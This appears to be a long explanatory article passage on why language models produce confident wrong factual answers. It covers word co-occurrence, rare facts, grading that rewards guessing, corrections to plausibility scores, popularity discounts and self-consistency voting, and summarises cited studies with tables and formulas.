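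After training on direct statements, the models gave "Copperton" a high probability after "The capital city of Andoria is". They gave it nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Models that trained on the clues distinguished the two. The researchers then asked several kinds of question, with these results for LLaMA 3 8B:

| Question | Direct statements | Clues |
|---|---|---|
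| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same question with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Both copies answer the direct question perfectly, so it can't distinguish them. The last question reveals the difference because answering it requires combining two facts. A version with 70 billion parameters had a similar gap on the last question, 35.0 percent against 91.2, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

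The experiment added a few dozen facts to pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may learn common facts better during pretraining because those facts appear in enough variations.

Models may pick up these pairings early in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, through its training and compared its social stereotypes with word pairings in the training text. The correlation rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. This fits the idea that models learn which words go together before they learn much else about them, but the study measured stereotypes, and a model might learn facts such as capitals on a different schedule.

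### Facts that seldom appear

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen it can't work it out, and these wrong answers don't come from a famous wrong date. Kalai and Vempala had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its text must make some errors on such arbitrary facts. Their proof holds however the model is built, and even if the data contains no mistakes. A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict its training text badly, and pretraining adjusts the model to predict that text well.

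The later paper extends the proof to models that answer questions and sometimes decline. It gives a lower limit that holds with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share whose fact appears exactly once. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

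The share *s* matters because of a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text will probably be new. The share of facts seen once can therefore be used to estimate how many questions will concern facts the model has never seen.

Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is roughly true only for very large samples. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18 percent for 100 million examples and less than 8 percent for one million.

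Country capitals appear many times, so *s* is close to zero and the formula sets no useful limit and can't explain why GPT-Neo answered Toronto. Repeated mention doesn't guarantee a right answer. Books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented references, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

When a model has no stored answer and no obvious default, its guesses tend to differ. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave a statistical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a group-buying scheme, and all three were wrong. Guesses like these are easy to catch by comparing answers.

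Many questions about rare facts have an obvious default answer. Someone who doesn't know where *La Promesse* comes from might guess France from the title, and a model might make the same guess every time. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could match concepts in specialist catalogues with their identification codes. Models did better on pairings that were common on the web. Mistakes by Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended toward concepts that are mentioned often on the web, while GPT-4's mistakes showed no such tendency. So guesses about a rare fact may vary or may repeat the same familiar answer, depending on the question and the model.

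### Mistakes that people write down

Other wrong answers appear in the training text because people believe them. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, tests for these with questions that many people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. The largest models of the time generally gave the least truthful answers, perhaps because they were better at imitating what people write, including the mistakes.

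Assistants have improved since then. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can find a widespread myth and train a model to reject it, but they can't do the same for every error about an obscure person's birthday.

Copied mistakes may also be harder to expose by reasoning. People who believe a myth often write arguments for it, so a model can learn the false answer together with several reasoning paths that lead to it. The wrong answer that Toronto is the capital of Canada has no such arguments behind it, because hardly anyone believes it.

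### Why word frequency isn't enough

These causes could suggest that a model simply gives whichever answer contains the most common word. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested that idea on 105 models. Of its 96 prompts, 95 asked for one member of a category, such as a tree or a vegetable, in a single word, and the other said only to pick a word. Most models answered each prompt eight times.

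The answers varied little. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named, and carrot 92 percent of the vegetables. When asked for any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

Parikh compared this with a hypothetical program that picks among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is in general text. On average, the program would give the models' most frequent answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the models.

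The models' most frequent answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 cases. A program that always picked the most common word would be more uniform than the models, but its answer would usually differ from their most frequent one. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", yet it accounted for only 4 of the 828 vegetables. "Serendipity" was only the 113th most common of the 122 words that the models picked.

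Frequency still had some influence, as more common words within a category tended to be given as answers more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But Parikh counted how often each word appears overall, not how often it appears with the name of its category. "Oak" may lead because it often appears near "tree", just as "Toronto" often appears near "Canada". The census is therefore evidence against plain word frequency as the explanation, but co-occurrence could still explain the results.

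It also measures preferences rather than mistakes, since "oak" is a correct answer when a model is asked to name a tree. People have favourites too, although weaker ones. In 20 categories that psychologists had tested on American students, the most common answer made up 36 percent of the students' first responses and 69 percent of the models' answers.

To see where the preferences come from, Parikh ran the prompts on models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the favourite of the 105 models changed like this:

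| Stage | Share |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23% |
| Training on example answers | 54% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% |

Some of the first jump is just the model learning to answer at all, because a pretrained model often continues a question with unrelated text. Parikh therefore also read the probabilities directly. Among about six popular answers in each category, the pretrained model already ranked the favourite first in 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Training on example answers left that figure unchanged but raised the favourite's share of the total probability for those answers from 0.44 to 0.58. So the preference mostly came from pretraining, and post-training strengthened it.

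By contrast, the pretrained OLMo model never picked "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after training on examples it did so 14 percent of the time. Only 395 of the 2.15 million examples contain the word. In some of those, an artificial tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". Parikh doesn't show that this caused the preference.

Reasoning made the answers more conventional. Of 25 models that allowed Parikh to switch reasoning off, 22 gave more typical answers with it on.

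### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers grade models in a way that discourages the models from saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. For example, a model that guesses a person's birthday earns the point about once in 365 tries.

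"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect:

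*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score for guessing is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, but would gain 0.6 under ordinary grading.

Kalai and colleagues tried this in 2026 with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

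| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, usual question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on the usual questions, but it made more than three times as many mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with o4-mini wrong on 75 percent of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26 percent.

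The last row gives the results when GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer. Its share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. The model evidently had a candidate answer for nearly every question.

This shows that instructions can change how often a model guesses, but not that benchmark scores caused developers to train models that guess. Testing that would require comparing models whose developers had used different scores. GPT-5-mini is also a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it usually declines to answer, which lowers its accuracy. Benchmark scores may therefore give developers an incentive to train models that guess without determining what they release.

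### How often recent models are wrong

Kalai and colleagues also gave SimpleQA to four larger models in February 2026, without telling them how they would be graded. They published each model's accuracy and a second score that subtracts a point for every mistake. The difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
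| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro made about the same number of mistakes, but Gemini answered almost every question and was usually right. Claude declined a third of the questions and got 45 percent of those it answered wrong, close to GPT-5's 47 percent.

These models date from 2025, and all four companies have since released newer ones. The questions are also harder than most that people ask, because the makers of SimpleQA chose ones that strong models found difficult. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used more than 100 easier questions that its researchers wrote about their own specialities. DeepSeek-V3 got 75.0 percent right and 22.4 percent wrong, and declined 2.6 percent. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 73.7, 25.0 and 1.3 percent. These differences are small compared with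 the variation between runs, so reasoning brought no clear benefit.

Models can avoid most of these mistakes by looking up the answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of the test, reports nearly perfect results when models can use tools such as web search. The error rates above apply when a model has to rely on memory.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple consistency check on the four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer otherwise.

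| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the mistakes made by the first three models, but it also removed some right answers. Accuracy fell for every model, so the check looks harmful under ordinary grading. It removed only a third of Claude's mistakes. Claude had already declined many questions, perhaps including those on which its guesses would have varied most. Most of the remaining mistakes are ones that a model makes twice, as it would if it had learned to associate Canada with Toronto.

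## How plausibility is scored and how the scores can be corrected

Comparing a model's answers won't expose a mistake it repeats. The probabilities it assigns to candidate answers are more informative, because they show how close the alternatives came. A weak model asked for Australia's capital may rank Sydney above Canberra partly because "Sydney" is the more common word, and a formula that corrects for word frequency might reverse the order. Researchers have tried several such formulas, and have also asked models to rate candidates directly from 0 to 100.

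### Long and short answers

The simplest plausibility score is the probability of a candidate's whole text after the question. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same ranking. For a question *x* and an answer *y* with *n* tokens:

raw score = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This score keeps the bias toward short answers, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for models in Italian, points out.

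The usual remedy is to divide the raw score by *n*, the number of tokens. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. Another version divides the raw score by the number of characters instead.

The three scores can disagree. In this invented example, "Sydney" is one token, while "Canberra" and "Melbourne" are two tokens each:

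| | Token probabilities | Raw score | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.20 |
| Canberra | 0.25 × 0.98 | −1.41 | −0.70 | −0.18 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 × 0.99 | −2.31 | −1.16 | −0.26 |

Scores nearer zero are better. The raw score puts Sydney first. Dividing by the number of tokens puts Canberra first, but it also lifts Melbourne above Sydney, even though the model gives Sydney three times the probability. This happens because the token "bourne" is nearly certain after "Mel", which raises Melbourne's average. *Under the Influence* (2026) likewise objects that dividing by length replaces a bias toward short strings with one that depends on how the program splits words into tokens.

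No version of the score is best in every case. In tests of very small models, *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing the score by the number of characters often worked better than dividing by the number of tokens on two sets of commonsense questions. The reverse was true for some models trained to produce answer labels. In *Evalita-LLM*, the choice of divisor made no significant difference when the options were of similar length.

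Elsewhere the choice of formula changes the results considerably. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a small English model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy was 71.6 percent with raw scores, 66.6 percent when they were divided by the number of characters, and 65.7 percent when they were divided by the number of tokens. A Spanish model trained on the same knowledge did worse under every formula, but both models got about 33 percent right when they had to write out their answers. So the gap between the models probably came from how the options were worded.

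In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) evaluated six small Norwegian models in two ways that differed in the scoring formula and several other choices. The model that ranked first in one evaluation ranked last in the other. They recommend dividing the score by the number of characters, though for small models this formula won only 55 percent of its comparisons with other formulas.

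### Answers that compete with their synonyms

A model also has to divide its probability among all the ways of writing an answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice. But a model that interprets the question correctly will give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and "whirlpool bath" may get less than a common word like "cup".

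Rare wording has a similar effect. When GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America, it gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the option is written "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability.

Canberra has no common synonym, so it loses little in this way. It does suffer from being a rarer word than Sydney, and Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that addresses both problems:

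score = P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | neutral phrase)

The neutral phrase is a short text that suits the task but doesn't contain the question, such as "the answer is:". A score of 50 means the answer is 50 times as likely after the question as after the phrase alone. The logarithm of this ratio is called *domain conditional pointwise mutual information*. The researchers use a phrase instead of no text because models give erratic probabilities for fragments without context.

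### Sydney and Canberra after the correction

Here are the numbers for the weak model imagined in the first section, with invented probabilities for the neutral phrase:

| | After the question | After "the answer is:" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.010 | 50 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.001 | 400 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 |

Canberra now comes first by a wide margin. But suppose another model is more strongly drawn to Sydney:

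| | After the question | After "the answer is:" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.80 | 0.010 | 80 |
| Canberra | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 |

Sydney still scores higher than Canberra after the correction. Sydney is ten times as likely as Canberra given the neutral phrase, so the correction can only overcome a lead of less than ten to one, and the lead here is twenty to one.

Dividing by the neutral probability removes the effect of Sydney's general fame but not of its connection with Australia. The question mentions Australia and the neutral phrase doesn't, so a model that has merely learned to associate the two names will still give Sydney a high ratio.

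A different phrase could change the result. After "a city in Australia is:", the second model might give Sydney a probability of 0.60 and Canberra 0.02. The ratios would then be 1.3 for Sydney and 2 for Canberra, so Canberra would score higher. But the formula doesn't determine which phrase to use, and anyone who tries phrases until the right answer scores highest must already know that answer.

The correction can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.90 as the capital of France and Lyon 0.01, but gives them 0.02 and 0.0001 after the neutral phrase. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 45 for Paris and 100 for Lyon, so the corrected score ranks Lyon higher.

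### How well the correction worked

Holtzman and colleagues tested the ratio on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now several generations old. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
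| ARC Easy (science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The ratio did best on most of the 16 tests but worst on ARC Easy and HellaSwag. On those two, how natural an answer sounds is useful evidence about whether it is right, and the ratio divides that evidence out. In HellaSwag, a program wrote the wrong continuations, and many are strange sentences even on their own, so their low probability is a good reason to reject them. In ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, such as the standard explanation of how clouds form.

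The researchers reversed the questions in COPA to test whether competition between wordings explained the gains. In one original item, GPT-3 scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". "It was crowded" has the higher raw probability, but "it was 3 AM" has the higher ratio. In the reversed version, the model scores "the bar closed" after each possible cause, so the scored words are the same for every candidate.

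The reversal worked as intended for this example. In the original version, the log-probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and −20 for "it was 3:30AM", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. In the reversed version, both scored about −12.

Overall, however, reversing the questions improved the accuracy of raw probability for only four of the eight model sizes, and for the largest model accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent. The reversed questions sound less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Still, the experiment is only weak evidence that synonyms were the main problem.

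The ratio was also less reliable in other tests. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that GPT-3's developers found a similar correction helpful on only 5 of 17 datasets, and suggests that the benefit depends on how capable the model is. Qian and colleagues measured how clearly each formula separated a model's results from chance. The ratio won 66 percent of its comparisons on models with 2 billion parameters, but only 17 percent on three models with 7 to 9 billion.

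### Scores that a model states

A model can also state a plausibility score as a number. PlausibleQA, the source of the earlier New York and Memphis example, is a dataset of 10,000 factual questions. Mozafari and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write ten wrong answers to each question, score each answer from 0 to 100 and give a reason. New York outscores Memphis largely because it is more prominent, and Sydney would presumably score well for the same reason.

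Scores that the model gives to all ten candidates in one reply are called *listwise*. They tend to be round numbers such as 10, 15 or 25. For finer distinctions, the researchers also had the model compare the candidates two at a time. They repeated each comparison three times and kept the majority verdict. The model compared every pair in both orders, which made 90 comparisons per question and 900,000 in total.

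A statistical model then turned the wins and losses into *pairwise* scores. One such model, called Bradley–Terry, looks for scores that fit this rule as closely as possible:

chance that A beats B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

A candidate with a score of 60 should therefore beat one with a score of 20 three times out of four.

Listwise and pairwise scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The highest figure comes from a version that used the listwise scores as its starting values, which accounts for some of the agreement. Llama also produced both sets of scores, so both could contain the same mistakes.

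In a more independent test, six people judged which of two wrong answers was more plausible, for five pairs from each of 100 questions. The model's choice matched the human majority 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement was 87 percent on easy items and 69 percent on hard ones.

PlausibleQA's prompt included the right answer and asked the scoring model to assume it didn't know that answer. The human judges also saw the right answer. PlausibleQA therefore ranks wrong answers against one another but doesn't test whether the scoring model could have told them from the right one.

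Stated ratings aren't consistently better than probabilities. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared both with reference rankings. When Qwen2-7B ranked the likely colours of objects, its stated rankings had a correlation of 0.57 with the reference, compared with 0.50 for its probabilities. On open questions about everyday life, the correlations were 0.29 for stated rankings and 0.45 for probabilities.

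Their own method instead measures how much the meaning of "There is a penguin" changes when a colour is added, on the assumption that a plausible colour changes it less. This reached 0.63 on colours with a model trained on both text and images, which show colours that text leaves out.

### Adjusting for popularity

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, use stated scores to estimate how hard a question is. Their method, Q-DAPS, treats a question as hard if many wrong answers seem about equally plausible. It first lowers the scores of popular candidates:

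discounted score = plausibility × (1 − α × popularity)

Popularity comes from views of the candidate's Wikipedia page, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The setting α controls the strength of the discount. The researchers illustrate this with the question of who is regarded as the father of modern behaviourism. The right answer, John B. Watson, is not among the 20 candidates. With α at 0.5, some of the scores change like this:

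| Candidate | Plausibility | Popularity | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.F. Skinner | 80 | 0.890 | 44.4 |
| Albert Bandura | 70 | 0.373 | 56.9 |
| Edward Thorndike | 60 | 0.198 | 54.1 |
| Clark Hull | 50 | 0.050 | 48.8 |
| Sigmund Freud | 10 | 1.000 | 5.0 |

Skinner drops from first place to fourth. Q-DAPS then divides each discounted score by the total, so that the resulting shares *p* add up to one, and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

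difficulty = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all candidates) ÷ log₂ N

*N* is the number of candidates. The difficulty is 1 when all candidates have equal shares. For the 20 psychologists, the entropy is 3.97 and log₂ 20 is 4.32, so the difficulty is 3.97 / 4.32 = 0.92. Four candidates with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent would have a difficulty of only 0.42.

To test the method, the researchers split each of four datasets into an easier and a harder half and gave the questions to ten models. They measured how well the halves were separated using Cohen's *d*, which is the gap in average accuracy between the halves divided by the spread among the models. A higher value means a clearer separation.

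| Dataset | Q-DAPS | Without the discount | Without being told the right answer | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| QASC | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Natural Questions | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The rival method measures how improbable the right answer is under a large Llama model. Q-DAPS separated the questions better even without the discount or access to the right answer. Its lead is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best α and number of candidates for each dataset. With one setting for all four datasets, *d* was still 0.81.

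It is less clear why the discount helps. Popular candidates tended to come earlier in the model's list, but neither popularity nor position predicted the model's plausibility ratings. Freud was the most popular candidate in the example but scored only 10. If popularity doesn't raise the ratings, lowering popular candidates' scores doesn't correct an error in the ratings.

The ratings also depend on how the researchers ask for them. For the question of which snooker player was known as "The Grinder", the model gave most candidates a score of 1 when it rated them separately, and the difficulty was 0.56. When it rated them together, the scores varied more and the difficulty was 0.99. Comparing candidates two at a time produced contradictions.

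A candidate's score also depends on the other candidates in the list. For a question about Alaska's most popular attraction, the prompt normally named the right answer, Denali National Park, and told the model to leave it out. When the prompt no longer did this, the model gave Denali a score of 100 and rated the wrong answers far lower than before. The question's estimated difficulty fell from 0.99 to 0.75.

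A low difficulty rating doesn't mean that models will answer correctly. For Aristotle Onassis's original nationality, "Greek" scored 0.74 and every other candidate scored far less, so Q-DAPS rated the question easy. All the tested models answered "Greek", but the dataset's answer is "Turkish", because of where he was born. That answer is debatable, but the same error could occur on a question with a clear answer, such as Australia's capital. If Sydney were far more plausible than any other wrong answer, Q-DAPS would rate the question easy even though Sydney would be especially tempting.

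### Choosing an answer with a popularity discount

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a popularity discount to choose the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions and varied how popular the wrong options were while keeping the right answer the same.

The popularity of the wrong options hardly affected some small models. Llama-3-8B scored 45.5 percent when every wrong option was more popular than the right one and 44.9 percent when every one was less popular. The researchers suggest that famous names with little connection to the question are easy to rule out. Larger models were affected more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 67.3 to 58.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6 to 55.4 percent.

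Popularity seems to affect models' probabilities more than it affects their stated ratings. Wikipedia views had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with signs of familiarity inside 22 open models, but less than 0.24 with the plausibility scores GPT-4o gave the wrong options. The two correlations come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The correction multiplies each option's probability by a weight and then rescales the results to add up to one:

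weight = 1 − b × popularity ÷ highest popularity among the options

A further step moves the probabilities closer together when the discount is strong. The program estimates the strength of the discount, *b*, from features such as the model's confidence, after being fitted to a small set of questions with known answers.

When all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, the discount raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 percentage points across eight models. But in that setting, a program could score 100 percent by ignoring the question and picking the least popular option. When the right answer was the most popular option, the average gain was only 2.2 points. The large gain therefore shows that the discount works when the popular options are wrong, and a user facing a new question wouldn't know whether they are.

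### Why rescaling is not enough

The option people rate as most plausible is not always the official answer. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 ratings for the options in 250 questions about everyday life. Each person rated no more than one option per question, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). In 22.4 percent of the questions, the option with the highest average rating differed from the benchmark's answer.

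One question asks how Ash will feel after making up for a failed test by retaking it. "Proud" had an average plausibility score of 4.8, ahead of "relieved" at 4.2 and "accomplished" at 3.6, but the benchmark marks "proud" as wrong. Many of the other questions were also ambiguous or had options that didn't fit, so the benchmark may often be at fault. When people saw all the options together, they chose the official answer about 70 percent of the time on these questions, compared with over 92 percent on the rest.

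Rescaling still can't reliably identify a capital city, even though the question has a definite answer. Suppose a model gives Lisbon a probability of 0.80 as the capital of Portugal and Porto 0.04, and after the neutral phrase it gives them 0.010 and 0.001, the same numbers as in the second example with Sydney and Canberra. A formula that uses only these numbers must treat the two questions alike, so if it replaces Sydney with Canberra, it also replaces Lisbon with Porto. Adding popularity wouldn't help if Lisbon were as popular as Sydney and Porto as popular as Canberra. Prelec and colleagues' proof about votes and confidence uses the same kind of argument.

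Rescaling can still improve average accuracy if the errors in a set of questions are mostly in the same direction, as they may have been in OpenBookQA. But a check can reject Sydney and keep Lisbon only if it has information that distinguishes the two cases, such as the constitution's rule about where Australia's capital can be.

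## Sampling many reasoning paths and voting on their answers

A reasoning path can supply information that a plausibility score lacks. For example, a model that writes out its steps may recall the constitution's rule about Sydney. But it may also fail to recall the rule, or make a mistake after recalling it. *Self-consistency*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore samples many reasoning paths for the same question and returns the most common answer.

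### How the vote works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample *N* reasoning paths separately, at a temperature above zero so that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each path.
3. Merge answers that differ only in form, such as "18", "$18" and "18.00".
4. Return the answer with the most votes.

The number of votes for an answer *a* is a sum over the paths:

votes(a) = 1[a₁ = a] + 1[a₂ = a] + … + 1[a_N = a]

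Here aᵢ is the answer from path *i*, and 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. The steps don't appear in the formula, so a path with a false step counts as much as a sound one.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracts 20 from 60 and gives the wrong answer, 40. Two sampled paths reach the correct answer, 25. One subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20.

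Extracting and merging answers can distort the vote count. Wang and colleagues prompted the model with worked examples ending in "The answer is", and on arithmetic questions their program read the first number after those words. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes a model that seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options per question. The number fell to four once Althoubi excluded replies that a program couldn't match to an option. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends voting mainly where a program can match answers reliably.

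The original experiments used 40 paths per question. These are some of the results for PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time:

| Test | One greedy path | Vote of 40 paths |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |

The gain depended on variety among the paths. Another model, LaMDA-137B, solved 17.1 percent of GSM8K problems with a single greedy path. Voting on the greedy answers from 40 shuffled orderings of the worked examples raised this to only 19.2 percent, while voting on the answers from 40 sampled paths raised it to 27.7 percent.

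These models are long out of date, and voting has fewer errors to correct in current ones. In Althoubi's tests, four open reasoning models already solved about 95 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with one path per problem. Sampling eight paths and voting raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average.

### What the vote needs to succeed

With enough paths, the right answer is almost certain to win the vote if it is more probable than any other single answer, even if its probability is below one half. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this with the law of large numbers. As the number of paths grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong answer approaches 1 if the right answer is more probable and 0 if it is less probable.

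A probability above one half is enough to put an answer ahead, because no rival can then match it. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats this as a special case of the general condition. *CITE* (2026) points out that an answer can be well ahead of every rival even when the rivals' combined probability is higher than its own.

Suppose a weak model reaches Canberra on 40 percent of its paths. In one version, the other paths divide equally among Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, with 20 percent each. In the other, they all reach Sydney. If the program breaks ties at random, the vote returns Canberra this often:

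| Number of paths | Wrong answers spread over three cities | All wrong answers are Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 63% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% |
| 101 | 99% | 2% |

A single path is equally accurate in both versions. With 11 paths and Sydney as the only rival, Canberra needs at least six votes:

P(Canberra wins) = Σ from k = 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* paths from 11. With three rival answers, Canberra can win with five votes or fewer, because the other votes are usually split among them.

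Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give limits on these chances. Let *p* be the probability of the right answer, *q* that of its strongest rival and *m* the number of possible answers. If *p* is greater than *q*:

P(vote is wrong) ≤ (m − 1) × (1 − (√p − √q)²)ᴺ

If *q* is greater than *p*:

P(vote is right) ≤ (1 − (√q − √p)²)ᴺ

Both limits shrink exponentially as the number of paths grows, so voting settles on the most probable answer, even if it is wrong. The limits are too loose to be useful for 11 paths, but they show that voting works better when the mistakes are spread over more answers. If Canberra has probability 0.4 and three rivals have 0.2 each, each additional path multiplies the limit by about 0.97. With six rivals at 0.1 each, the factor is 0.90, so the limit falls about three times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

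Li and Long also counted votes on MATH-500, using nine paths per problem. A wrong answer beat the right one on 28.4 percent of problems for GPT-4.1-mini and 27.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, 6.6 percent of all problems were ones where at least one path reached the right answer but a wrong answer won the vote. On the other problems where a wrong answer won, no path reached the right answer, so no way of counting the votes could have recovered it.

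A large test usually contains both kinds of question. As developers add paths, the vote quickly becomes reliable on questions where the right answer is much more common than any wrong one, then gradually starts to fail on questions where a wrong answer is slightly more common. This could explain a finding by Chen and colleagues, cited in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls to the model grows. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting reduced accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested with small models.

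### How reasoning can change the winner

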